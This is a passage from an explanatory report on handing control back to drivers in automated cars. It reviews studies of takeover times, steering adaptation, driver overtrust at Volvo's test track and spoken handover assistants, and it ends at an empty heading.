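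American guidance at the time called for a "sufficiently comfortable transition time", and Merat and colleagues suggested that 40 seconds might qualify. They measured that time from when the driver was already responsible for steering, and some of the improvement in her steering may happen only once her hands are on the wheel. Giving her 40 seconds' notice before she takes over would therefore not necessarily make her steering stable at once. Eriksson's drivers, who chose when to take over, were still steering more than usual 20 seconds later. Longer notice can give a driver time to look around, but she may still need a quiet stretch of road to get used to driving again.

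Also, "settled" here means only that steering and lane position stopped changing much. The researchers compared two automated drives with each other and did not establish that drivers had returned to their normal manual standard.

Some later accounts misdescribe these experiments. Eriksson's review of 25 earlier papers lists the Leeds lag of 10 to 15 seconds as the longest response time to a takeover request, but the Leeds drivers received no request. *Handover Issues in Autonomous Driving* (Morgan, Alford and Parkhurst, 2016) describes the unscheduled switch-offs as responses to a critical event, but only the driver's gaze triggered them.

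### The VENTURER trial at lower speeds

Morgan and colleagues wrote their review to prepare for the VENTURER trial near Bristol. They found that earlier researchers had mostly studied experienced, high-mileage drivers on simulated motorways, often with a single takeover near the end of a long drive. The trial concerned driving in towns, where a person might take over several times in a short journey at much lower speeds. Its investigators therefore tested frequent handovers at 20 to 50 mph, included less experienced drivers, and used both a simulator and a converted Bowler Wildcat off-road vehicle on a real circuit.

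The project's insurance and legal report, AXA's *Are we ready to ‘handover’ to driverless technology?*, divides the time a driver takes to resume driving into two intervals. Takeover time runs from the request until the driver touches the controls. The handover period then lasts until her driving is no longer measurably different from her normal manual driving.

On average, drivers in the simulator took just under three seconds to reach the controls at 20 mph and about two seconds at 50 mph. Despite the quicker response, the car travelled farther at 50 mph before the driver touched the controls, covering about 45 metres compared with about 27 metres at 20 mph.

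Drivers coped better with frequent handovers than the investigators had expected from earlier studies, but they still took a noticeable time to return to normal. After taking over, they drove more slowly, which suggests caution, and had less control of their steering at every speed. AXA was concerned about their position in the lane at 50 mph, particularly if many cars on a busy road handed back control at the same place and two drivers drifted towards each other.

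The investigators proposed that a car should slow down before handing over control, for example to 40 mph. This is sensible on an urban road, but on a motorway a slow car among vehicles doing 70 mph could be a new danger. They also proposed leaving lane-keeping assistance on during the handover to help the driver steer at first.

AXA also drew conclusions for insurers. Because the trial was small, it probably missed the slowest people, and a standard based on the average would give them too little time. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable driver would do, but nobody had yet established what a reasonable driver does in the seconds after a handover. AXA thought the results did not support making a driver responsible immediately after she had been disengaged from driving. It also expected unplanned takeovers to be harder, which is plausible, but the trial did not test any.

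### How far the car travels

At 70 mph a car covers 31.3 metres every second, so the times from Southampton and Leeds translate into long stretches of road.

| Interval | Time | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Eriksson's fastest takeover in the simulator | 1.97 s | 62 m |
| Median after watching the road | 4.56 s | 143 m |
| Median after reading | 6.06 s | 190 m |
| Normal minimum wait under UN Regulation 157 | 10 s | 313 m |
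| Eriksson's slowest takeover | 25.75 s | 806 m |
| Time for steering to settle in the Leeds study | 35 to 40 s | 1,095 to 1,252 m |

Under request-and-confirm, the car keeps driving until the driver presses the button, so most of these distances are less alarming than they look. They matter mainly for deciding where the car should ask the driver to take over. If the commuter's car asked half a mile before her exit and she was as slow as Eriksson's slowest driver, she would confirm just as she reached it, with no road left to check her mirrors, change lanes or get used to the steering.

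The Leeds distance differs in kind because the driver is responsible for the car throughout. If the commuter's steering took as long to settle, she would travel more than a kilometre before it did. A planned request should therefore come early enough for her to confirm and for her steering to settle. If confirming took 25.75 seconds and settling took 40, she would travel about 2,060 metres, or a mile and a quarter. This is a rough upper figure for ordinary takeovers, since it combines the slowest person's time in one experiment with the average in another, but a car with a planned exit could easily make the request that early.

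An unplanned request cannot always give a driver as much time as she needs. If a car waits ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², it stops 17.8 seconds after the request. A driver who needed 25.75 seconds would then have been stationary for almost eight seconds, but at least she would not have taken over a moving car before she felt ready.

### Why a fast response can be a poor one

Drivers respond quickly when they have little time, and they often drive badly as a result, so the speed of their response is a poor measure of a takeover system. Liang and colleagues call the time that the car allows the "time budget". They cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, who found that longer budgets generally went with slower responses and better takeovers.

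Several of the experiments that Eriksson reviewed illustrate the pattern. In a study by Payre and colleagues, drivers given 30 seconds' notice took an average of 8.7 seconds to respond in one test and 6.8 in another. With two seconds' notice, they took 4.3 seconds, which was more than two seconds too late. Gold and colleagues compared five seconds' notice with seven. Drivers with five seconds responded sooner, but they braked harshly, changed lanes abruptly and sometimes stopped unnecessarily. In an experiment by Damböck and colleagues, drivers given eight seconds' notice performed about as well as people who had been driving manually.

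Eriksson explains this with a model by Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, in which the quality of control depends on how much time a person has and how predictable the situation is. When a driver has very little time and the situation is very unpredictable, her actions are "scrambled", or chosen almost at random. With somewhat more time and predictability, she responds to whatever stands out most, such as the brake lights directly ahead. She follows a plan only when she can look further ahead, for example by letting a van pass before she moves out. She might brake within a second when her actions are scrambled but wait four seconds when she is following a plan, so judging her by response time alone would favour the worse response.

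Drivers can take the right action but perform it badly. Morgan and colleagues describe a 2009 simulator study by Merat and Jamson in which drivers started braking as soon as they heard the alert, but braked less effectively than people who had been driving manually. Merat and Jamson blamed lost situational awareness. But the comparison was not quite fair, because the automated car had dealt with some hazards by itself and drivers may have expected it to deal with the rest. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a more extreme result from Gruden and colleagues, some of whose drivers pressed the brake pedal, which a log would record as a prompt takeover, and then did nothing else to avoid a collision.

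Traffic also affects response times. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, younger drivers with nothing else to do responded in an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Talking on the phone changed the averages by less than 0.4 seconds. Drivers probably respond more slowly in dense traffic because they have more to take in before they can safely act, so a system that rewarded fast responses would put the most pressure on them when they need the most time to look.

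Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the time budget rises above what a driver needs, but get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who gets a request long before anything happens may take it for a false alarm and ignore it, or become less alert while waiting. The relationship is qualitative, so it does not establish how many seconds are too many.

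They propose an adaptive time budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need on this road and adds a margin. Eriksson had suggested a simpler version that gives a few more seconds to drivers who have been looking away from the road. Most response times are close together but some are much longer, so a prediction that is right on average can be much too short for the slowest drivers. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton urged designers to accommodate the full range of response times instead of the mean or median.

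Request-and-confirm makes it easier to allow for slow drivers, because the car can wait for a driver to confirm without predicting exactly how long she will take. The car still needs a time limit, after which it begins a safe stop. A longer limit doesn't help a driver who confirms before she understands the traffic situation.

Some cars give the driver almost no time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles that reached the limits of their steering systems and began to leave their lanes. One requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds beforehand, and the other 0.47 seconds. Even the fastest takeover Eriksson recorded, 1.21 seconds in a later test on real motorways, would have come more than half a second too late.

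### From the simulator to the road

Nobody can be hurt in a simulator, so people may behave differently there. Eriksson checked this by repeating the watching condition with twelve drivers in a Tesla Model S on the M40 and M42 motorways. The car's Autopilot steered and controlled speed, a qualified safety driver sat in the passenger seat, and an added screen displayed the same requests as in the simulator.

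The median takeover time fell from 4.56 seconds in the simulator to 3.08 on the road, and the slowest time fell from 25.75 seconds to 15.41. Perceived danger may have made drivers quicker on the road, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Drivers on the road could take over by braking, steering or pushing a stalk beside the wheel, instead of having to find a button on a touchscreen. They had also taken extra driver training, which the insurance required, and had used driver assistance before.

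Eriksson concluded that simulators are valid for comparing conditions, even if the absolute times differ. His main evidence was a correlation of 0.97 between takeover times in the simulator and on the road. He matched the two groups by age and sex, then sorted each set of times from shortest to longest before comparing them. The sorting makes this evidence weaker than it seems, because two lists that both rise will usually correlate strongly. The result shows that the two sets of times were distributed similarly, each with a long tail of slow times, but not that a person who is slow in the simulator will also be slow on a motorway.

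Larger datasets show a similar gap. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, compared with 2.72 seconds in Zhang's meta-analysis. But the two groups of drivers may not be comparable. Google, for example, reported an average of 0.84 seconds for its professional test drivers, whose job was to watch the car and intervene. Their times do not show how quickly a commuter who has been answering emails would take over, and neither do those of Eriksson's Tesla drivers, who had no magazine to read.

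In VENTURER, the gap between accepting control and exercising it appeared only on the road. Drivers on a real road may therefore signal that they accept control sooner than simulator studies predict, but then take longer to start steering. Shortening a transition period just because times look faster on the road would be risky.

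## Two experiments in which ready drivers still failed

Takeover times measure how soon drivers act, but researchers have shown in real cars that a driver can act promptly, with her eyes on the road, and still be badly prepared. At Stanford University, drivers who knew that a car's steering had changed still steered it unevenly at first. On a Swedish test track, more than a quarter of the people supervising a highly reliable car ran into an obstacle they were looking at.

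### A lane change with altered steering

Holly Russell and colleagues published the Stanford experiment as *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles* (2016). Russell's doctoral thesis, *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties* (2015), describes the method in detail. Ten people aged 23 to 64 drove X1, a car that Stanford students had built without a mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Software set how far the road wheels turned for each movement of the steering wheel, so Russell could change the steering and keep everything else the same.

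On each run, cruise control brought the car up to about 8 m/s (18 mph) along a ten-foot lane between traffic cones. Near the end, a light on the front bumper signaled the driver to move one lane left or right. She had 2.8 seconds to do so, then braked to a stop. The car steered itself back to the start while she worked the pedals, and this return trip represented a period of automated driving.

For the first four runs, the steering ratio was 15:1, so the driver had to turn the steering wheel 90 degrees to turn the front wheels by six. For the next ten runs it was 2:1, so 12 degrees was enough. Russell then restored the original ratio for six more runs. Kubota (2016), writing for Stanford's news service, reports that 22 drivers took part in the published research, but only some experienced the change of ratio. The researchers warned all of them about the changes, and the drivers could try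 the steering on the straight before they had to change lanes.

The change in ratio imitates a change in speed. In a steady turn, the rate *r* at which a car changes direction, divided by the steering wheel angle *δ*, is

*r*/*δ* = *U* / [*N*(*L* + *KU*²)],

where *U* is the speed, *N* the steering ratio and *L* the distance between the axles. *K* describes how much the car resists turning as it goes faster. If *K* is zero, making the ratio 7.5 times smaller has the same effect on *r*/*δ* as driving 7.5 times faster. Russell compares it to going from about 9 mph, a speed for car parks, to 67 mph.

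On their first run with the sensitive steering, the drivers reversed the direction of the steering wheel far more often than before. They also steered faster, had a jerkier ride, and reached the peak of their steering movement sooner after the light came on. All four measures differed significantly from the last normal run. The drivers improved quickly at first, then more slowly. By the tenth run, none of the measures was significantly different from normal, although steering speed and jerkiness had not fully returned to their normal levels.

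When the normal ratio returned, the drivers reached their steering peak significantly later than they had at the beginning. According to Kubota, they turned the wheel too little to complete the lane change, so they probably had to keep turning it for longer. This effect had disappeared by the sixth run.

No driver missed the lane change because of the new steering ratio. One driver's paths were so similar across all twenty runs that those from the altered runs hardly stood out, even though the driver's hands had worked much harder to produce them. But drivers steered less smoothly and lost some of their capacity to deal with anything else.

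### Why knowing did not correct the hands

Russell explains the result by motor adaptation, in which the brain adjusts its control of a movement after the movement's effect changes. An experienced driver has an internal model of the car, a learned prediction of how it will respond. She uses it to choose how far to turn the wheel beforehand, rather than turning it a little at a time and waiting to see what happens. Watching the road lets her correct any remaining error.

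If the steering has become 7.5 times as sensitive, a movement of the usual size turns the car much too far. The driver steers back, but she bases her correction on the same outdated model of the steering, so she overshoots again and has to reverse. This cycle caused the drivers' wobbling. It died down because the drivers corrected their models a little with each error.

A warning does much less to correct the model. Ilana Nisky, one of the researchers, told Kubota that this is the difference between explicit and implicit learning. A driver who is told the steering is sensitive can decide to turn the wheel less, but a lane change is a continuous movement, and the driver has no practised sense of how much less to turn at each moment. Similarly, someone driving a hire car with sharp brakes may jerk to a stop at the first traffic light even after being warned.

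The late steering peaks after the normal ratio returned are the best evidence that the drivers had learned something they could not switch off. If they had only been following a conscious rule to turn less, they could have dropped it at once. The evidence is limited because the other three measures showed no aftereffect.

Very sensitive steering may also be harder to use, even for someone used to it. In the simulator experiment in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle Itself?*, people found a sensitive setting more effortful than a less sensitive one. With the sensitive setting, they kept their lane less well on straight roads but did better in curves. This might explain some of the wobbling at Stanford, but not most of it, because the drivers came close to their normal steering while the ratio was still 2:1.

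Russell tested other changes on the same course. When she made the wheel much heavier, as if the power steering had failed, drivers hardly changed how they steered, perhaps because they stiffened their arms. Drivers seem to rely much more on how far the car turns for a given wheel angle than on how hard the wheel is to move. A car that hands back control with heavier steering than before may therefore cause little trouble, but one that turns more sharply may cause a lot.

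Drivers also differed widely. When Russell reversed the steering, so that turning the wheel left sent the car right, one driver followed nearly the same path as before from the first attempt, while another immediately steered off the course. When the car imitated an icy road, drivers who steered gently barely noticed a difference, because they never approached the limit of the simulated grip. Drivers who steered more aggressively had to adapt. A car that allowed every driver the same few seconds to get used to the steering would give some more time than they need and others too little.

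### How far the steering result applies to real takeovers

Russell and her colleagues chose the change in handling, and many takeovers involve no similar change. A commuter who lets her car drive once she has joined the motorway hands over and takes back control at about 70 mph, so her internal model of the car's handling should still be roughly right. A mismatch is more likely when she takes over from a traffic-jam system as the queue clears. Russell gives the similar example of someone who drives through a city, lets the car drive on the highway, and then suddenly has to steer at highway speed.

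Even there, the real change would usually be smaller than the one in the experiment. The comparison with 9 and 67 mph assumes that *K* is zero, but most cars resist turning somewhat as they speed up. If this halved a car's response at 67 mph, the steering would be just under four times as sensitive as at 9 mph. Russell also cites a study by McRuer and colleagues in which drivers kept to a lane about equally well with steering ratios from 9:1 to 25:1. That task needed only small corrections, so moderate changes may matter little until the driver has to swerve.

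On the other hand, the low speed at Stanford made mistakes unusually harmless. A car that points two degrees away from its lane drifts sideways at about 0.3 metres per second at 18 mph, but at more than a metre per second at 67 mph. The experiment reproduced how quickly a fast car turns, but not how quickly it leaves its lane. In simulator tests by Pick and Cole that Russell describes, drivers had just over a second for each half of a double lane change at 87 mph. When the ratio changed, their paths varied more than those of Russell's drivers, partly because they had less time and partly because they were told to stay close to the centre of the lane.

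The experiment does not establish how many seconds a driver needs to adapt. Russell writes of adaptation over "several seconds", but she scored each run of about 15 seconds only once on each measure, and the scores kept improving over several runs. The drivers also had a break from steering between runs, which a person who has just taken over on a motorway does not get. Lene Harbott, another of the researchers, told Kubota that anyone designing a handover would need detailed research on that method.

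### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

The Swedish experiments involved Level 2 driving, in which the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. Trent Victor of Volvo Cars and colleagues published the crash results in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). For *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues reviewed video of 76 of the drivers to see when each one reacted.

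The drivers sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a test track near Gothenburg and followed another, robot-controlled XC90 at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat controlled the drivers' car so that it appeared to drive itself extremely well, a common way of imitating technology that does not yet exist.

The researchers told all the drivers beforehand that the system had limits, that they had to supervise it all the time, and that they could steer or brake whenever they wanted. They gave objects in the lane as one example of when a driver must step in. Sixty drivers learned this in detailed classroom training, and the other 16 read instructions.

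During the drive, an experimenter in the back watched each driver's eyes on video. Drivers who looked away from the road for too long or too often got a message on the instrument panel to look ahead, and if they ignored it, they got stronger warnings, including sounds. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. If they let go for more than five seconds, they saw a reminder, and after ten seconds they heard one too.

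After 30 minutes without trouble, the car came over a crest and the driver could see an obstacle in the lane about 200 metres ahead, 11 seconds away. It was either a stationary inflatable car or a bag of rubbish. The vehicle in front then hid it for several seconds before swerving out of the lane at the last moment. When the obstacle was fully visible again, the driver had about two and a half seconds to avoid it. The driver's car did not brake or give any warning.

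Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle.

| Group | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Obstacle was a car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Obstacle was a bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| Afterwards reported high trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Afterwards reported medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

For most of the final 13.5 seconds, more than 90% of the drivers had their eyes on the road at any given moment, and in the last two seconds all but one watched it continuously. Yet of those who crashed, only 67% had put a hand on the wheel by the time of the collision, only 52% had begun to steer, and none had braked.

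### Waiting for the car to act

Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers crashed because they expected the car to deal with the obstacle. In interviews and questionnaires that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them it might not. About three-quarters said they had realised too late, or never, that they needed to do something.

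The timing supports this account. Drivers who reported high or low trust first showed surprise at almost the same point, typically about 7.5 seconds before they would reach the obstacle. But the typical low-trust driver started steering 1.91 seconds before reaching it, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.10 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Both groups had noticed that something was wrong, but the high-trust drivers took longer to decide that they had to deal with it.

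Pipkorn and colleagues interpret the wait using predictive processing, a theory that Engström, Bärgman and colleagues applied to driving in *Great expectations*. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what a person will sense, and when a prediction is wrong, the person either changes it or acts to make it come true. The important signal here is looming, the growth of an obstacle's image as it gets closer. A driver who is steering for herself expects little looming and reacts when she sees more, but one who thinks her car is about to brake expects the obstacle to loom for a while first, so the same sight doesn't alarm her.

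At a steady speed, an obstacle's image grows at a rate proportional to 1/*d*², where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, so the rate roughly triples between 1.91 and 1.10 seconds away. By this estimate, the typical high-trust driver let the obstacle loom about three times as fast before steering.

The theory fits the timing of drivers' surprise better than the timing of their steering. A car is wider than a bag and so looms faster, and drivers showed surprise about two seconds earlier when the obstacle was a car, but they did not start steering significantly earlier. High trust does not fully explain the crashes either, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that those who crashed may have stopped following the road from moment to moment and were watching only in a general way. This is plausible, but nobody measured it directly.

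Another problem is that drivers rated their trust after the event. Someone who has just sat still while her car hit an obstacle has a reason to say that she trusted it rather than admit that she was slow. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and late responses as an association, not proof of a cause. The track had no other traffic, and drivers who knew that staff were behind them may have doubted that anyone would let them come to harm. Some may also have thought a bag was not worth swerving for, though drivers hit the imitation car about as often as the bag.

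*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) later found a similar gap between looking and acting under different conditions. It compared people's responses to hazards in a simulator, by day and after dark. Automation had no consistent effect on how soon people first looked at a hazard. But when the hazard became a real danger, they began to respond significantly later with automation than in manual driving, and they came closer to a collision. Most people driving manually had already acted before the danger forced them to.

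### What a press, a grip or a glance would have shown

The Stanford drivers were miscalibrated in their steering responses, one of the three ways in which a driver can be miscalibrated. They knew the course and knew that the car had changed. If the car had asked them to press a button to confirm that they were ready, they could honestly have pressed it. Their hands were on the wheel and they were looking ahead for the light, so they would probably also have met the attentiveness criteria in UN Regulation 157. The problem showed only in their steering, after they had taken control.

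The Swedish drivers were wrong about what the car would do. They could see the obstacle, and nothing suggests that those who crashed were unable to steer round it. A button press at the start would have recorded that they agreed to supervise the car, but they had already agreed to that by taking part in the training. A camera checking whether their eyes were on the road would have passed nearly all of them during the last two seconds.

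Pipkorn and colleagues directly compared 60 drivers and found that those who had to hold the wheel started steering no earlier than those who didn't. Reaching for the wheel is very quick, so already holding it saves little time if the driver has not decided to act.

When drivers' hands were free, however, those with low trust typically took hold of the wheel 2.40 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and those with high trust 1.23 seconds before. A driver who takes hold of the wheel without being told to probably thinks she may have to use it. If a rule makes everyone hold the wheel, the car can no longer detect this from when she takes hold. The rule may still have other benefits. Holding the wheel makes it harder to use a phone, and Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues in which drivers who had to hold the wheel after ignoring reminders to look at the road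 were better at correcting a car that drifted out of its lane.

A longer record of where the drivers looked might have worked better than a single check. In an analysis by Tivesten and colleagues, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, about 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the previous half-hour. Using this as a test would require knowing how many careful drivers do the same. The test would also be no use in a Level 3 car, where the driver is allowed to look away for the whole journey.

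None of the Swedish drivers received a takeover request, which limits what their crashes show about request-and-confirm. A driver who receives a request learns that she needs to drive, which contradicts the belief that the car will handle whatever is ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that a prompt would have made the drivers respond sooner, but did not test one.

A driver could still make the same mistake after confirming a takeover if steering assistance and distance control stay on, as they can in the American version of Drive Pilot. She is then in much the same position as the drivers near Gothenburg, in charge of a car that has just driven itself without a mistake. If a vehicle ahead swerves and reveals a stationary one, she too may wait for her car to act.

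## Spoken handovers that tell or question the driver

The researchers near Gothenburg told drivers what their car could not do more than half an hour before that information mattered. A car could instead brief the driver just before she takes over, or ask her a question she can answer only if she has looked. Jediah Clark, Neville Stanton and Kirsten Revell of the University of Southampton tried both in driving simulators. They took their methods from jobs in which people regularly hand dangerous work to one another.

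### Handovers in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals

Clark (2020), in *Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles*, reviewed 83 sources on handovers in healthcare, aviation, energy production and other work. In the exchange most like offer-and-confirm, one pilot says "you have control" and the other immediately replies "I have control". The reply shows that both know who is flying. It does not test what the second pilot knows about the flight, but she has usually been sitting in front of the same instruments.

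In a read-back, the person taking over repeats what she has just heard. If a doctor says "fifteen" and the nurse repeats "fifty", the doctor can correct her. Saying the words aloud may also help the nurse remember them. But a driver can correctly repeat that there is a red car on the left without looking left.

Checklists guard against omissions by the outgoing person. British air traffic controllers use the mnemonic PRAWNS, which stands for air pressure, runway, area, weather, non-standard priority information and the strips that show each aircraft's status. Investigators partly blamed the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster on one shift's failure to tell the next that a pump's safety valve was missing. The next shift started the pump. A checklist can show that the outgoing person covered every item, but not that anyone took the information in. Some of the researchers Clark cites also warn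 that a rigid list encourages one person to talk and the other just to listen.

Air traffic controllers also check performance when they hand over. The incoming controller plugs in a headset, listens to the radio traffic and studies the radar before taking over. The outgoing controller then stays briefly to watch her work.

| Practice | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| "You have control", "I have control" | Both people agree who is in control | What the new person knows |
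| Read-back | She heard the words correctly | Whether she has looked or understood |
| Checklist | The outgoing person covered every item | Whether she took it in, and anything not on the list |
| She asks questions | The gaps she knows about | The gaps she does not know about |
| She answers questions | She knows those particular facts | Everything nobody asked about |
| Overlap | How well she does the work at first | Problems that appear after the other person leaves |

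Drivers are harder to prepare than these professionals. Clark points out that an airline pilot needs 1,500 hours of flying to qualify fully, whereas Britain sets no minimum number of driving lessons. But some of the professionals' habits would be easy to copy. Energy plants allow more time for a handover when the incoming worker has been away longer, and a car can record exactly how long its driver has been occupied with something else, such as answering emails.

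### Two people driving one car

Clark, Stanton and Revell, in *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover*, fitted a Land Rover simulator with two steering wheels and two sets of pedals. Forty people aged 18 to 61, paired with strangers, handed a car back and forth on a simulated motorway. The person driving played the part of the automation. An experimenter tapped that person on the shoulder about once a minute to signal a handover.

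In the first and last of six rounds, the pairs could say whatever they liked. In between, they followed four scripts, in an order that varied from pair to pair:

- **Read-back:** the person driving went through a checklist of controls, hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and next action, and the other person repeated each item.
- **Guided questions:** the person driving asked about the same items, for example what was in the left lane, and the other person looked and answered.
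- **Open questions:** the person about to drive asked whatever she wanted to know.
- **Countdown:** a 60-second timer ran down and nobody passed on any information. Volvo had shown a design like this in 2015.

In the first round, people were left to hand over in their own way. In 85% of handovers, one person announced the handover and the other agreed, as they could have done with a button, and neither said anything about the road. When they did pass on information, it was usually about the speed, other vehicles or the car's position. Some also asked for a change of speed or position before the handover, which a driver with only a confirm button cannot do.

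In the last round, these bare exchanges fell to 30%, and the average handover covered 1.6 kinds of information, up from 0.39. Clark and colleagues took this as a sign that training could help. But the pairs had just completed four rounds of scripts, so some may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Even then, nobody chose read-back, and those who used the guided questions typically asked only whether the other person's hands and feet were on the controls.

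Participants found read-back and guided questions significantly more demanding and less usable than open questions or the countdown. Nine called read-back frustrating and eight called it inefficient, although nine thought it made the handover safer. The countdown was easy, but eight people considered it unsafe and seven found it stressful. One said they didn't always check everything because they felt pressure to take over quickly.

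The script also affected the driving somewhat. Speed dipped briefly by about the same amount after every kind of handover, but in the first five seconds the car moved sideways faster after guided questions than after read-back or open questions. Clark and colleagues suggest that this may be because drivers had to search the road for answers. If so, the only script that made drivers look for themselves also made their driving the least steady at first. However, the script had them moving into the left lane for an exit, so some of the sideways movement may have been deliberate.

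The experiment did not test what participants knew about the traffic. The person taking over had also driven the same road about a minute earlier and could watch it from the next seat, so they had little awareness to rebuild. The results are better evidence of what drivers will tolerate than of whether these methods raise awareness, which Clark and colleagues left to later research.

### What drivers asked for

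Open questions were the most popular script. People using it exchanged an average of about two kinds of information per handover, compared with 1.6 in the last unscripted round. They asked about immediate threats, speed and what lay ahead, such as traffic, petrol stations and speed cameras. Clark and colleagues recommended that a car should let drivers ask for information, keep its own messages short, adapt to personal preference and find an efficient way to confirm that the driver has taken the information in.

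They acknowledged that a driver using open questions may never ask about something she needs to know. The commuter will not ask about a motorcycle in her blind spot if she has no reason to think one is there. Clark, Stanton and Revell (2017), in *Handover assist trials in highly automated vehicles*, also collected recommendations from people who had tried four spoken methods, and concluded that designers should combine several approaches. For example, a car could mention the motorcycle unprompted and then invite questions.

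For *Automated vehicle handover interface design*, Clark, Stanton and Revell (2020) had separate groups of learner, intermediate and advanced drivers design handovers. The learners and intermediate drivers wanted the car to guide them through the takeover with plenty of information, presented to more than one sense, while the advanced drivers wanted less. In his thesis, Clark warns that this may reflect complacency as well as skill, and argues that all drivers should get the essential information and choose only whether to get the rest.

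The advanced group also proposed "ghosting" the car's control before the handover. This presumably means that the driver moves the wheel and pedals along with the car before those inputs take effect. It is the only suggestion here that might have helped the Stanford drivers, who struggled with steering but would have answered questions about the road correctly.

### When the car asks the questions

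Clark's next experiment used a simulated automated car that questioned its driver. While the car drove itself, drivers played Tetris on a tablet for one or ten minutes. When a countdown reached zero, the seat vibrated and the car asked five questions, chosen at random from a list of ten. The driver answered aloud, a researcher marked the answers, and the car repeated any question she got wrong. She then pressed two buttons to take over. Each driver did this 12 times.

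Sixty-five people took part, but Clark could use eye-tracking data from only 30. Those 30 looked longest at the road, then at the instrument panel. The time they spent looking at each area correlated with the share of questions about it (*r* = 0.71). Clark, Stanton and Revell concluded that speech directed drivers' gaze effectively and could be a reliable way to raise awareness.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because every driver was questioned before taking over. About 60% of the questions were about the view ahead, where a driver about to take over would look anyway. Drivers also looked mostly at the road in the minute after the handover, when there were no questions. The questions may well have directed their gaze, but measuring how much would have required a comparison group that heard only the alert.

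The questions also show how hard it is to write good ones. The car could ask about the colour and type of the vehicle in front, the weather, the lane, whether there was a corner, the speed, the range left on fuel or battery, and the time. None of the questions required the driver to check a mirror. The road was always straight, the weather was always sunny, and drivers were told to keep to the middle lane, so after a few handovers a driver could have answered four of the ten questions from memory without looking up from the tablet.

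Wrong answers also had little effect. If the driver got fewer than half the questions right, the car gave an extra warning and handed over anyway. After the first of four drives, drivers could reduce the number of questions to one. The questions therefore worked as a reminder to look, and pressing the buttons was still the only condition for taking over.

### An assistant that answers

For his last experiment, Clark built a spoken assistant called Steeri, based partly on a workshop with five human factors specialists. One suggestion from the workshop was a fixed sequence of phrases like those used in aviation, including "take control" and "control accepted". Steeri told the driver what was about to happen and what she had to do, while a head-up display showed the same information low on the windscreen. In the fullest version, it also invited questions before a routine handover. When the driver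 had heard enough, she said "I am ready to take control", and Steeri then prompted her to press a button.

Forty-six drivers aged 22 to 75 tried this version of Steeri, another that took no questions, and a simpler system with coloured lights, beeps and brief spoken prompts, modelled on Cadillac's Super Cruise. They read a book or used their phones while the car drove for two to five minutes at a time. With each system, they made two routine takeovers and two emergency ones. In the emergencies, the car told them to watch the road, and the automation switched off one to ten seconds later.

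Thirty-eight drivers liked the simpler system least, and 29 preferred the version of Steeri that took questions. Both versions of Steeri scored better for trust, acceptance and workload. Drivers turned the wheel slightly less after taking over with Steeri, which Clark interprets as better control.

Letting drivers ask questions made little measurable difference. Drivers rated the version of Steeri that let them ask questions as better at communicating, and some said they liked asking partly because it relieved the boredom. But they steered no better with it than with the version that only talked, and scores for trust and workload did not differ significantly between the two. The improvement over the simpler system must therefore have come from something both versions shared, such as the fuller spoken messages, the display or the animated face, which Clark did not test separately.

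A researcher in the control room chose or typed Steeri's answers, so the experiment did not test whether a real car could understand its driver over music and passengers. It also did not measure what the drivers knew when they said they were ready. A driver is less likely to say "I am ready to take control" by accident than to press a button by accident, but the statement is still her own opinion of her readiness.

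The Southampton researchers also worked with the University of Cambridge and Jaguar Land Rover on takeover displays that drivers could customise. According to the University of Southampton, the project studied drivers in road vehicles as well as simulators. *Effects of customisable HMI on subjective evaluation of takeover experience* (Kim, Revell and colleagues, 2021) examined how drivers rated takeovers with such a display on the road. These ratings can help a manufacturer make a system that people will use, but they cannot show whether a driver who has turned off half the messages is less aware of the situation than one who has kept them on.

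### Pointing out what matters

Carrier Management (2016), an insurance trade publication, reported on a study in which spoken alerts during a video-simulated self-driving ride improved people's memory of the events announced. This benefit is narrow, so it matters which events the car announces. A driver who remembers an alert about low tyre pressure may still know nothing about the traffic.

Sester and colleagues propose that the car pick out the objects that matter for the next few seconds and direct the driver's attention to them. The idea is untested, but simulator experiments are planned. The car would combine its sensor data with digital maps, and perhaps with data from other vehicles, so it could point out objects the driver cannot see. It might display the objects on the windscreen, suggest what to do, and put them in order, for example the car in front first and then the one approaching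 fast from behind. It could also track the driver's gaze to check whether she had looked at each one.

Sester and colleagues do not specify how the car would select the relevant information. If the briefing includes too little, it may omit the one vehicle that matters, but if it includes everything, the driver has to sort through it while the traffic changes. If the car is handing over because heavy rain has impaired its sensors, the briefing is also least reliable when the driver most needs it. She might trust it anyway and check only the places it mentions.

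The most useful message may sometimes be about the car itself. The drivers near Gothenburg could already see the obstacle, so a warning that the car would not brake or steer might have helped them more than having the obstacle pointed out. But a car can give that warning only if it detects that it has missed something.

### A press and an answer compared

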